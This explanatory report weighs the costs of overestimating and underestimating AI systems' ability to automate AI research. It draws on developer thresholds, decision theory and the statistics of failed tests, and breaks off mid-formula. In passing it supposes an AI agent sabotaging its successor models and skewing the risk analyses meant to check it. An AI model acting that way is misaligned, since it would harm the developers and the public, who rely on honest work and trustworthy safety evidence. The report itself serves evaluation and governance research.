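# The costs of underestimating and overestimating AI's ability to automate AI research

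## Automated AI research and the two ways to misjudge it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI. People who build AI models choose ideas to try, write the code and collect the data for an experiment, run it (often across many machines, watching for failures) and interpret the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly these stages and counts any degree of AI involvement as automation, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out the whole process. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, have each predicted an automated AI researcher within a few years.

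Automated AI research matters because it could create a feedback loop. AI systems could improve the software behind the next generation, bringing it sooner, and that generation could then do the same for its successors. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this limited, and they note that scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could weaken the effect. If the loop occurs, dangerous abilities may arrive before the defences against them, and companies and governments would have less time to react.

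Developers therefore test their systems for this ability, but they can miss it in a system that has it or report it in one that doesn't. Whether they make either mistake depends largely on how they set up the test.

### One agent, two tests

An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act over many steps, might be tested twice on how much it can speed up the code that trains another model. In the first test, it has two hours and no internet access. In the second, it has several days, a large allotment of computing power, and a program that reports how fast the code runs after each attempt. If the agent cut training time by 5 percent in the first test and 40 percent in the second (hypothetical figures), both results would be correct measurements of the same model.

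The difference lies in the agent's affordances, which are the time, compute, internet access, tools, hints and feedback it has to work with. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out the agent's best performance, for instance by rewriting the instructions until they suit it. Both affect results a great deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, time, user expertise and scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it act) among the things that substantially change performance. Professional evaluators also make mistakes in elicitation. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. In the October 2024 entry, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. Evaluators had not always let the model write out its reasoning, or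 sampled several answers and kept the best. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and began tracking such gaps.

A generous setting gives an AI system ample resources, such as time, compute and feedback, to test roughly the most it could do. A realistic setting gives the system the resources it would have in the use that evaluators are judging. The two can coincide. AI companies routinely work with days of compute and constant feedback, so a long test with both may be realistic for judging a company's own research. A short test is closer to the conditions of a customer with a laptop and an afternoon.

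Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent could transform its own research, and its evaluators run only the two-hour test. The agent scores 5 percent, and they report that it poses no concern. This is a missed capability, or false negative. Suppose instead that they run the long test, add hints that point towards a known solution, and report that the agent can do a performance engineer's job, although it would make no progress without the hints. This is a false alarm, or false positive. A high score in a generous setting is misleading only when someone applies it to conditions in which it does not hold.

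CSIS wants evaluators of dangerous capabilities to ask how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. Its examples come from cyberattacks, biology and weapons, but the same question applies to automated AI research. There the actor is usually the developer, which already has expert staff and enormous computing resources, so evaluators need to find out what the agent adds to them.

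### Capability, automation and acceleration

People use "AI can do AI research" to make three different claims, which concern capability, automation and acceleration. Capability is what a system can do in a test. Automation is how much of the research work it actually does. Acceleration is how much it speeds up AI progress. The acceleration factor is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period, so a factor of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did then.

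Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate AI research. To measure how much it *does*, they propose that companies survey staff, track how researchers spend their time and record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. The pace of progress needs separate measures. They also note that current benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mainly cover software engineering and provide little evidence about AI's ability to come up with research ideas or choose among them.

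The three can differ widely, as an example, again with invented numbers, shows. A research team needs 100 days to take an idea through to a result: 40 days of coding and analysis, and 60 days of waiting for training runs. Evaluators test the agent on tidy coding tasks with hints and instant scores, and estimate that it works ten times as fast as the staff. Coding and analysis would then take 4 days and the whole cycle 64, so they forecast that research will run at about 1.6 times its old speed. In the company, without the hints, the agent is only four times as fast as the staff, so coding and analysis take 10 days. But the staff also use it to improve the training code, which halves the running time and cuts the wait from 60 days to 30. The cycle now takes 40 days, and research runs at 2.5 times its old speed.

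The evaluators therefore credited the agent with two and a half times its real coding speed and still underestimated its effect on the team's pace, because they had tested it on work that was not holding the team up. Evaluators can also overestimate an agent's effect. If the agent did all the coding instantly but did not speed up the training runs, the cycle would still take 60 days, making it only 1.67 times as fast. A company could truthfully report that AI writes all of its code and still progress only 1.67 times as fast, or less if the supply of good ideas did not keep up with the faster cycles.

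This confusion has already arisen over the wording of a safety policy. In early 2026 Anthropic defined its threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder to meet if extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

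### What the companies count as crossing the line

A capability threshold is a level of ability or effect at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate ones in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since revised the threshold for AI research twice.

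The wording that follows comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic counts the threshold as met on either of two grounds. The first is substitution: its models could replace its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

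- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate. The doubling must hold against the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also against the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial share of the doubling (as opposed to more staff or more compute), so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

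Because gains compound, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision made clear that Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic wants to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a level pace may stay level. The choice is defensible, but it means that AI can make a very large contribution without meeting the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The phrase "observes or expects" also matters, because in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it expects to build, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*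 (2026).

Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop development. At this level, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security, keep comprehensive logs of all critical development work and use AI to analyse them, systematically check its models for unintended goals, test its safeguards with internal attacks that outperform its public bug bounty, and produce risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had finished the work on internal attacks by 6 October 2026.

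Anthropic's policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that would hold against teams backed by top-tier states, but it does not commit Anthropic to meeting that standard alone. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under this policy, a false alarm would mostly take up staff time and bring scrutiny, unless Anthropic were well ahead, when it could also bring development to a halt.

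Anthropic has since announced measures that do not depend on the threshold. In October 2026 it planned a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November it adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

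In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' acceleration thresholds. OpenAI's threshold, from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, is reached when a model produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is progress equal to the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. Google DeepMind's threshold, from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, is reached when people have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially", and it links the threshold to level 3 of its security scale. All three frameworks call for stronger safety, security or governance measures at their thresholds.

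### A shared floor

Anterola and colleagues show that progress at double speed and at five times speed can produce the same surplus if the faster speed lasts for less time. Suppose capability grows exponentially at a baseline rate $r_0$ per year. After a time $t$ at a faster rate $r$, it exceeds the trend by a factor of $e^{(r-r_0)t}$. Doubling the rate for one year gives a factor of $e^{r_0}$. Five times the rate for a quarter of a year gives $e^{4r_0 \times 1/4}$, which is also $e^{r_0}$. Either way, the company ends up one year of baseline progress ahead of where it would have been.

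The result assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies have the same baseline. It also uses Anthropic's April wording. The July version added the comparison with the fastest earlier period, which can only make Anthropic's test harder to meet.

From this they derive a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept: a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They propose measuring this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. An auditor would take two leading models from one company, released at least three months apart, divide the gain in score by the time between them, and compare the result with the company's earlier trend. The trend has to come from a fixed period, because if it kept updating, steady acceleration would raise the baseline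 too, and a break from the trend might never appear.

They tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. It scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of about 16.4 between two older Claude models. The ratio is 2.66, well short of five.

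Measured this way, the pace over those 134 days was also above two, so it passed the doubling in Anthropic's definition but fell far below the shared floor. A few months of scores cannot establish a year's progress or show that automation was the cause. The floor can also miss large gains. A company that progressed at three times the baseline for a whole year would gain two extra years of progress, twice the surplus on which the floor is based, without ever reaching the floor.

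Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking, since developers achieved a model's gain over its predecessor before that model existed to help them. They accept this because they want a minimum standard that no company could call too strict. Auditors could check whether a jump in compute explains a jump in scores, but they think faster progress may deserve safeguards whatever its source, because it would increase other AI risks.

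### What each mistake costs

If an assessment misses a capability, safeguards arrive late. The detection delay is the time between a system gaining a capability and an assessment reporting it, and during that time a company goes on treating a strong agent as a weak one. Staff may give the agent wide access to code and compute, and it may produce more work than they can review. An error or an act of sabotage could then pass into the models it helps to build. The company would also be protecting weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that could speed up a rival's research with security designed for something less valuable. Anthropic adds that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, which would make the later evidence suspect too. Delay also becomes more harmful as progress quickens. At an acceleration factor of 2, a six-month delay allows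 as much progress as a year did at the old pace.

A false alarm brings unnecessary restrictions. Anthropic's recent precautions, though not a response to a false alarm, give some idea of what such restrictions can involve. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. That delay matters because leading US developers are often only a few months apart. Delay also postpones the benefits that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects in medicine, science and poverty reduction. If a company holds an agent back from research, the agent cannot help with safety research either. Anthropic argues that if only the careful developers slow down, those with the weakest protections set the pace. False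 alarms can also reduce public trust. A company that announces a dangerous ability its system lacks has overstated its product's power, and people who notice may take later warnings less seriously, including true ones.

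## How decision theory weighs the two errors

A company can rarely be certain whether an agent has crossed a capability threshold, so it has to choose how much doubt to accept before it acts. In decision theory, acting has a lower expected loss than waiting once the probability of danger exceeds a certain value. That value depends only on the ratio between the loss from acting unnecessarily and the loss from failing to act when needed.

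### The action probability

Suppose a company has an agent that may or may not have the capability described in the company's threshold. The agent is called dangerous if it has the capability and safe if it doesn't. The company can act, which means applying the stronger safeguards, or it can wait. Its loss is F if it acts and the agent is safe (a false alarm), and M if it waits and the agent is dangerous (a missed capability). Both losses are measured relative to the right decision, which has a loss of zero.

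Let p be the probability that the agent is dangerous. Acting is a mistake only if the agent is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Waiting is a mistake only if the agent is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The right-hand side is the action probability. If F is 1 and M is 20, it is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. A company with those costs should restrict an agent even when the agent is very probably safe, and most of the restrictions it imposes near that probability will prove unnecessary.

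Weather forecasters use the same rule in slightly different notation. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. When six villagers run to help, they each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in all. If they stay at home and a wolf comes, they lose three sheep, worth $600 in all. The boy should cry wolf whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 60/600, or 10 percent. In this report's notation, F is $60 and M is $540, because the villagers would have lost $60 of work even if they had known about the wolf. The action probability is 60/(60 + 540), again 10 percent.

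Measuring the two errors from different starting points can easily make M wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on training classifiers whose errors have unequal costs, warns against economically incoherent cost tables. Peter Barnett made a mistake of this kind in the first version of *When should the fire alarm go off*, a blog post that models a sprinkler system. He wanted averting a fire to have a large payoff, but a reader pointed out that he had credited it inconsistently. The benefit of the sprinklers is only the avoided loss of the building, minus the cost of setting them off. The correction didn't change Barnett's conclusions, but the same mistake could considerably inflate M for a company.

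### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company thinks that 10 percent of systems like its new agent are dangerous, and it can run either of two tests. The generous test catches 95 percent of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 40 percent of safe ones. The realistic test catches 60 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. By the company's estimate, 100 out of 1,000 such systems are dangerous and 900 are safe.

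| | Generous test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged, of 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Safe systems flagged, of 900 | 360 | 45 |
| Probability of danger after a flag | 95/455 = 20.9% | 60/105 = 57.1% |
| Probability of danger after a clear result | 5/545 = 0.9% | 40/895 = 4.5% |

With F at 1 and M at 20, the action probability of 4.8 percent lies between the two results of each test, so the company should act on a flag and wait after a clear result, whichever test it runs. The expected loss per system adds up the chance of each mistake times its cost:

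- Generous test: 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.46
- Realistic test: 0.1 × 0.40 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.845

The generous test's loss is a little over half that of the realistic test, even though nearly four in five of its flags are false. A company that ran no test and restricted every system would lose 0.9 per system, so the realistic test saves it only 0.055. After a clear result from the realistic test, the chance of danger is still 4.5 percent, barely under the action probability. If M were 22 instead of 20, the company should restrict the system even after a clear result, so it would have no reason to run the test.

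For every 1,000 systems, the generous test catches 35 more dangerous ones than the realistic test but wrongly flags 315 more safe ones, which is nine extra false alarms for each extra catch. The generous test is therefore better only when M, the harm from missing a dangerous system, is more than 9 times F, the harm from a false alarm.

The break-even ratio is 9 here because the generous test gains 35 percentage points on dangerous systems, loses 35 on safe ones, and safe systems are nine times as common. The ratio would be 99 if only 1 percent of systems were dangerous, and 1 if half were. Two evaluators who agree about both tests and both costs can therefore disagree about which test to run if they start with different estimates of how likely the capability is.

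Someone who is unsure about M still has some reason to lean towards the generous test. A company that picks it when the realistic test would have been better loses at most 0.315F per system from the extra false alarms. If a company makes the opposite mistake and trusts the clear results, its loss grows as M rises. Barnett found a similar asymmetry when he simulated an alarm whose designer had misjudged the odds of disaster by a factor of 20. For his parameters, underestimating the odds could be much worse than overestimating them, especially for unlikely disasters with very large costs. The argument for the generous test assumes that F stays the same however often the alarm goes off.

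### When false alarms use up trust

F probably doesn't stay put. Suppose that each false alarm lowers by d the chance that people heed a later true warning. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance of such a warning, and that ignoring it costs the same 20 as a missed capability does now. The full cost of a false alarm is then

$$F = 1 + 0.5 \times d \times 20 = 1 + 10d.$$

If a false alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to respond (d = 0.05), F is 1.5. M is still more than 13 times F, and the generous test still has the lower expected loss, 0.64 against about 0.87. If a false alarm makes them 50 points less likely to respond (d = 0.5), F is 6 and the generous test has a much higher expected loss, 2.26 against 1.07. The ranking changes at a d of about 0.12.

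At d = 0.5, the company shouldn't even act on the generous test's flags. The action probability has risen to 6/26, or 23 percent, but a system flagged by that test has only a 21 percent chance of being dangerous. Ignoring every flag would result in a loss of 2.0 per system, which is less than the loss from acting on them.

Making M far larger than 20 helps the generous test less than one might expect, because ignoring a later warning would also do more harm. In this model, M can never exceed 2/d times F. Once d is above about 0.22, M/F can't reach 9, and the generous test is the worse choice at any value of M. The size of the catastrophe therefore can't settle the argument by itself. The answer also depends on how much trust a false alarm uses up, and the evidence on that is mixed.

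Roulston and Smith studied a related problem, in which a forecaster issues repeated warnings and the public complies less the more often they are false. In their simplest version, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58 percent, though it would be close to zero if only costs mattered. If the public is more tolerant of false alarms and protection costs 1 percent of the loss, the best threshold is about 30 percent, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half.

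The gains shrink to under 5 percent when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never come. That may be closer to the position of someone warning about automated AI research. Roulston and Smith also chose their assumed relation between warnings and compliance for convenience, and they say the real one is poorly understood.

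The credibility model omits two things that favour the generous test. First, missing a capability also reduces trust. If a company clears an agent that then does serious damage, people will have less faith in the next clear result, and M should include that loss. Second, the loss of trust from a false alarm depends on what the company announces. If it calls each flagged agent dangerous, it will be wrong four times in five, but if it reports a 21 percent chance of danger and four in five of those agents turn out safe, its forecasts were accurate.

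Roulston and Smith recommend giving probabilities so that forecasters can report what they believe and leave the decision to others. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which people who received numerical risks made better decisions than people who received only a best guess, though not the best possible ones. Probabilities can also be misheard. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy tells the villagers each time that the chance is small, but they hear a yes-or-no claim and decide he is an alarmist. Giving probabilities probably lowers d, but not to zero.

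### Is a miss always worse?

Missing a capability may always be worse than a false alarm, because a company can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't undo a catastrophe. The choice of test still depends on how much worse a miss is. In the worked example, a company that thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm should still choose the realistic test.

The reversibility argument also assumes that somebody will lift the restriction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways in which a pause in AI development can go wrong, and several of them are hard to reverse. A brief moratorium can become a permanent ban. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances more abruptly and dangerously when the pause ends.

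Some misses are reversible. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats a miss partly as a detection delay. If nothing has gone wrong by the time a test registers the capability, the company has run a risk for some months but can still add the safeguards. If someone has already stolen the weights or the agent has sabotaged its successor, the safeguards come too late to prevent the harm.

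Reversibility therefore depends largely on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose F is 1 for a restriction that ends after six weeks. If the same restriction runs for a year at the same weekly cost, F is almost 9, and an M of 20 is then far too small to reach the break-even ratio. A company can keep F low by deciding in advance when it will retest the agent and what result would end the restriction, or by starting with lighter measures. Theft and sabotage are much harder to reverse, which does give M more weight, though less than "always" suggests.

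### What delay costs

The benefits of advanced AI could make F very large. Bostrom starts with a deliberately simple choice between launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at once and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill everyone, would extend this to about 1,400 years by removing the effects of ageing. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

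A false alarm about an AI research agent usually causes a delay rather than forcing that choice. Bostrom's own figures give a rough estimate of the harm from a delay. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 7 million die in six weeks. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would have saved them all and that a six-week restriction postpones it by exactly six weeks. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. On these assumptions, an unnecessary restriction would be a terrible mistake, but a fairly small reduction in risk would still justify the chance of making it.

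Bostrom's later models, in which safety improves with time, support the same conclusion. For many settings of these models, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. In a version with repeated safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, rather than set a date in advance.

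He counts only the interests of people who already exist, a view he wrote that he wouldn't endorse all things considered, in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He notes from his earlier work that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Whom one counts can therefore determine whether a six-week delay is the largest loss in the calculation or a negligible one.

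Delay may also slow safety research. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system and use it as an assistant, with the quickest gains in the first weeks or months. If a false alarm keeps them away from the system, they lose that period. The company could avoid much of this loss by exempting safety research from the restriction. But if the alarm is correct, the exemption gives a dangerous agent access to the work meant to contain it, so the company would need to monitor the exempted work closely.

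What researchers achieve with any extra time also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling while finishing no more than 12 months late. The scenario's main figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. By the end, unprotected development would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to meet the ceiling.

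If the lab puts all of its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The lab has 30 months for all its work, including development. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the lab cannot keep both promises under any rule, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

The more productive safety research is, the stronger the case for caution. Acting on a true alarm prevents more harm, which raises M, and less of the time spent responding to a false one is wasted, which lowers F. A pause that moves all research computing to customers is the clearest bad case, because the models already in use still pose a risk and nobody learns how to reduce it. Among Gan's policies that begin with a period of pure safety research, the cheapest resumes development after 7.5 months. It costs customers 4.1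 percent of the value of five years' services if his assumption about the research's productivity is right.

### Rivals who don't stop

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much a company loses by restricting itself alone when three equal labs compete for a commercial prize. In this scenario, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a false alarm that delays a lab by six weeks lowers its chance of winning from 33 percent to 31 percent, and a six-month delay lowers it to 24 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a company can survive a short false alarm and that a long one would be a serious commercial loss.

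Rivals also affect the value of true alarms. The original calculation assumed that acting prevents all of the harm. On that assumption, if the precaution costs 1 and the harm costs 21, M is 20. If one company's restraint prevents only half of the harm, because a competitor builds a similar system anyway, M is 10.5 − 1, or 9.5, and the generous test is only slightly better than the realistic one. If restraint prevents less than about 48 percent of the harm, the company does better with the realistic test.

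In Gan's scenario, labs reduce the risk much more by slowing down together than by slowing down alone. Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule fixes the same share of computing power for research at every lab, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and if it slows only a little, they may not slow at all. Gan argues that the voluntary accord six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't change this, because it provides for safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed.

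The best response to the worry about rivals is therefore to hold them to the same threshold. When several companies share a threshold, such as the floor that Anterola and colleagues propose, a false alarm sets each company back less against its competitors, and a true alarm does more good. Some safeguards help a company even without an agreement. Better security around the weights, for example, helps it keep its lead by making the model harder for a rival to steal.

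### When the worst case decides everything

Most of M comes from outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad, and people disagree about how unlikely they are. According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the 25th and 75th percentiles of expert and forecaster estimates of AI's worst risks differ by a factor of about 100. In the worked example, a hundredfold range around 20 runs from 2 to 200. At M = 2, the action probability is 33 percent and the company should use the realistic test. At M = 20, it should use the generous test. At M = 200, the action probability is 0.5 percent, which is below the 0.9 percent chance of danger that remains after a clear result from the generous test, so the company should restrict the agent whatever the tests show.

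If M is large enough, then no test can clear a system. Some people take this as a reason to distrust the whole method. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very long-run effects are too uncertain to justify large near-term sacrifices. It notes that almost nobody would accept an appeal to such effects as grounds for a catastrophic war.

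The argument works well against estimates of M that rest mainly on distant generations. It is weaker when the harm would fall on people alive today. In the six-week example above, a tenth of a percentage point of risk mattered even though the calculation ignored future generations. The calculation should include the extreme outcomes of both errors, because false alarms can lead to them too. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail includes a permanent loss of AI's benefits and a slide towards totalitarian control to enforce the ban.

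To choose between the two tests, the company only has to judge whether M is more than 9 times F, so it doesn't need an exact value for M. It can also report how far its estimate would have to move to change the answer. If one estimate puts M at 10 times F and another puts it at 8 times F, they favor different tests, but the choice matters little because the two tests have nearly the same expected loss near the break-even point. *Robust Technology Regulation* instead looks for rules that perform best under the worst assumptions about how society will learn of a technology's harms. It arrives at a fairly simple rule, a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation.

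### Who sets the costs

So far the company has supplied F and M itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects to this practice. The paper is mainly about military AI, but its argument applies to any developer's threshold. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that scientists should estimate a risk, but that in a democracy the public should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the public's decision, and that they justify their choices by citing an arms race and speculative existential risks.

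A developer bears much of F, as lost time and revenue, but most of M falls on other people. In Gan's scenario of competing labs, each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates and keeps the whole commercial gain. As a result, a racing lab demands 33 times as much risk reduction before accepting a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together. Similarly, an honest company in the worked example can count only a third of an M of 20, get 6.7, which is below the break-even ratio, and pick the realistic test, when counting everyone's losses would have led it to pick the generous one.

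A developer can also gain from a false alarm. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that unsubstantiated claims about AI's abilities have helped justify the military use of unreliable systems. An overestimate can therefore lead to too little caution as well as too much, if the people who hear it decide they need the system. F should include the harm from this misplaced reliance, but a developer has little reason to count it.

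Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to set risk tolerances through democratic deliberation. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. Starr, an engineer, recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, reasoning that people already accept risks of that size in daily life. But in Starr's view, the limit's legitimacy would come from public institutions deciding whether to accept it.

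Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that such deliberation can take years or decades, but developers have to decide about agents they have already built. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) offer a partial answer for the meantime in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that companies first state how much risk they would tolerate, for example a maximum increase in the likelihood of a specified harm, then use this to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

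A company that followed this advice could also publish the F, the M and the prior probability behind its choice of test, so that outsiders could substitute their own values. If the generous test is the better choice under both the company's values and its critics', they needn't settle their disagreement before running it. If the two sets of values favor different tests, the public can at least see that the choice depended on the company's view of what other people stand to lose.

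## What a failed test can and cannot show

In the worked example, the company knew how often each test would miss a dangerous system. In practice, evaluators have only a record of which tasks an agent completed and which it failed, and they can usually learn more from a success than from a failure. If an agent cuts training time by 40 percent, it can do so under the conditions of the test, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may have set up the test badly.

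Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a system can do. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. A later effort, Project Naptime, put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Treating the original result as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

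Evaluators could avoid this mistake by finding the best scaffold before reporting, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell when they have found it. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) or a new way of using the model may still let a system pass a test it had failed. A system that narrowly fails at each part of a task might also learn what it lacks from material it reads while working.

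How much a failed test shows depends on who will use the system. To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators only have to draw out an ability better than likely attackers could, and they can have advantages such as access to versions without safety training. In automated AI research, the developer's own engineers may work with an agent for months and have strong reasons to improve its tools, so evaluators with only a week will struggle to match them.

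### When failure is convincing

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the task is much easier than that ability. An agent that can't repair a broken training script, even with ample time and help, probably can't run a research programme. The forum post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* says that, for many existing tests, a model that fails is probably safe but a model that passes may not be dangerous. One commenter asked for several levels of test, each reflecting a different degree of danger.

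*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would need to show to argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A team looks for ways the system could cause one and designs proxy tasks that the system would have to be able to complete in order to do so. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, and the developer must show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities. The team must also be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as users and the system itself, and the system must not acquire the ability to cause a catastrophe while it is in use.

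If a model still fails a task after fine-tuning on worked examples, Clymer and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the approaches in those examples. Barnett and Thiergart reply that evaluators have no examples of abilities beyond the human level. In automated AI research, this objection applies less to a system that would replace today's engineers, whose work evaluators can record, than to one that does research in ways no engineer has tried.

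Even a careful argument of this kind weakens as systems improve. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers such arguments good evidence for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in them should fall as test results approach a danger threshold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more pessimistic and states that current tests are generally not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

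### How many failures are enough?

Part of the problem is statistical, and evaluators can calculate it exactly. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. The table gives the exact bounds and the total time an agent would spend if each run took three days.

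| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on success rate | Total agent time at three days a run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 15 days |
| 60 | 4.9% | 180 days |
| 299 | 1.0% | 897 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 25 years |

After 60 straight failures, an agent could still succeed about one time in 20. Ruling out a success rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 straight failures.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treat the question as a formal hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a safety threshold $p_0$, such as 1 percent, and assume that the agent's true success rate is at least that high. They reject the assumption only if a result as poor as the one they observed would then be very unlikely. In the standard exact form of such a test, they can conclude that the rate is below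 $p_0$ after k successes in n independent runs if

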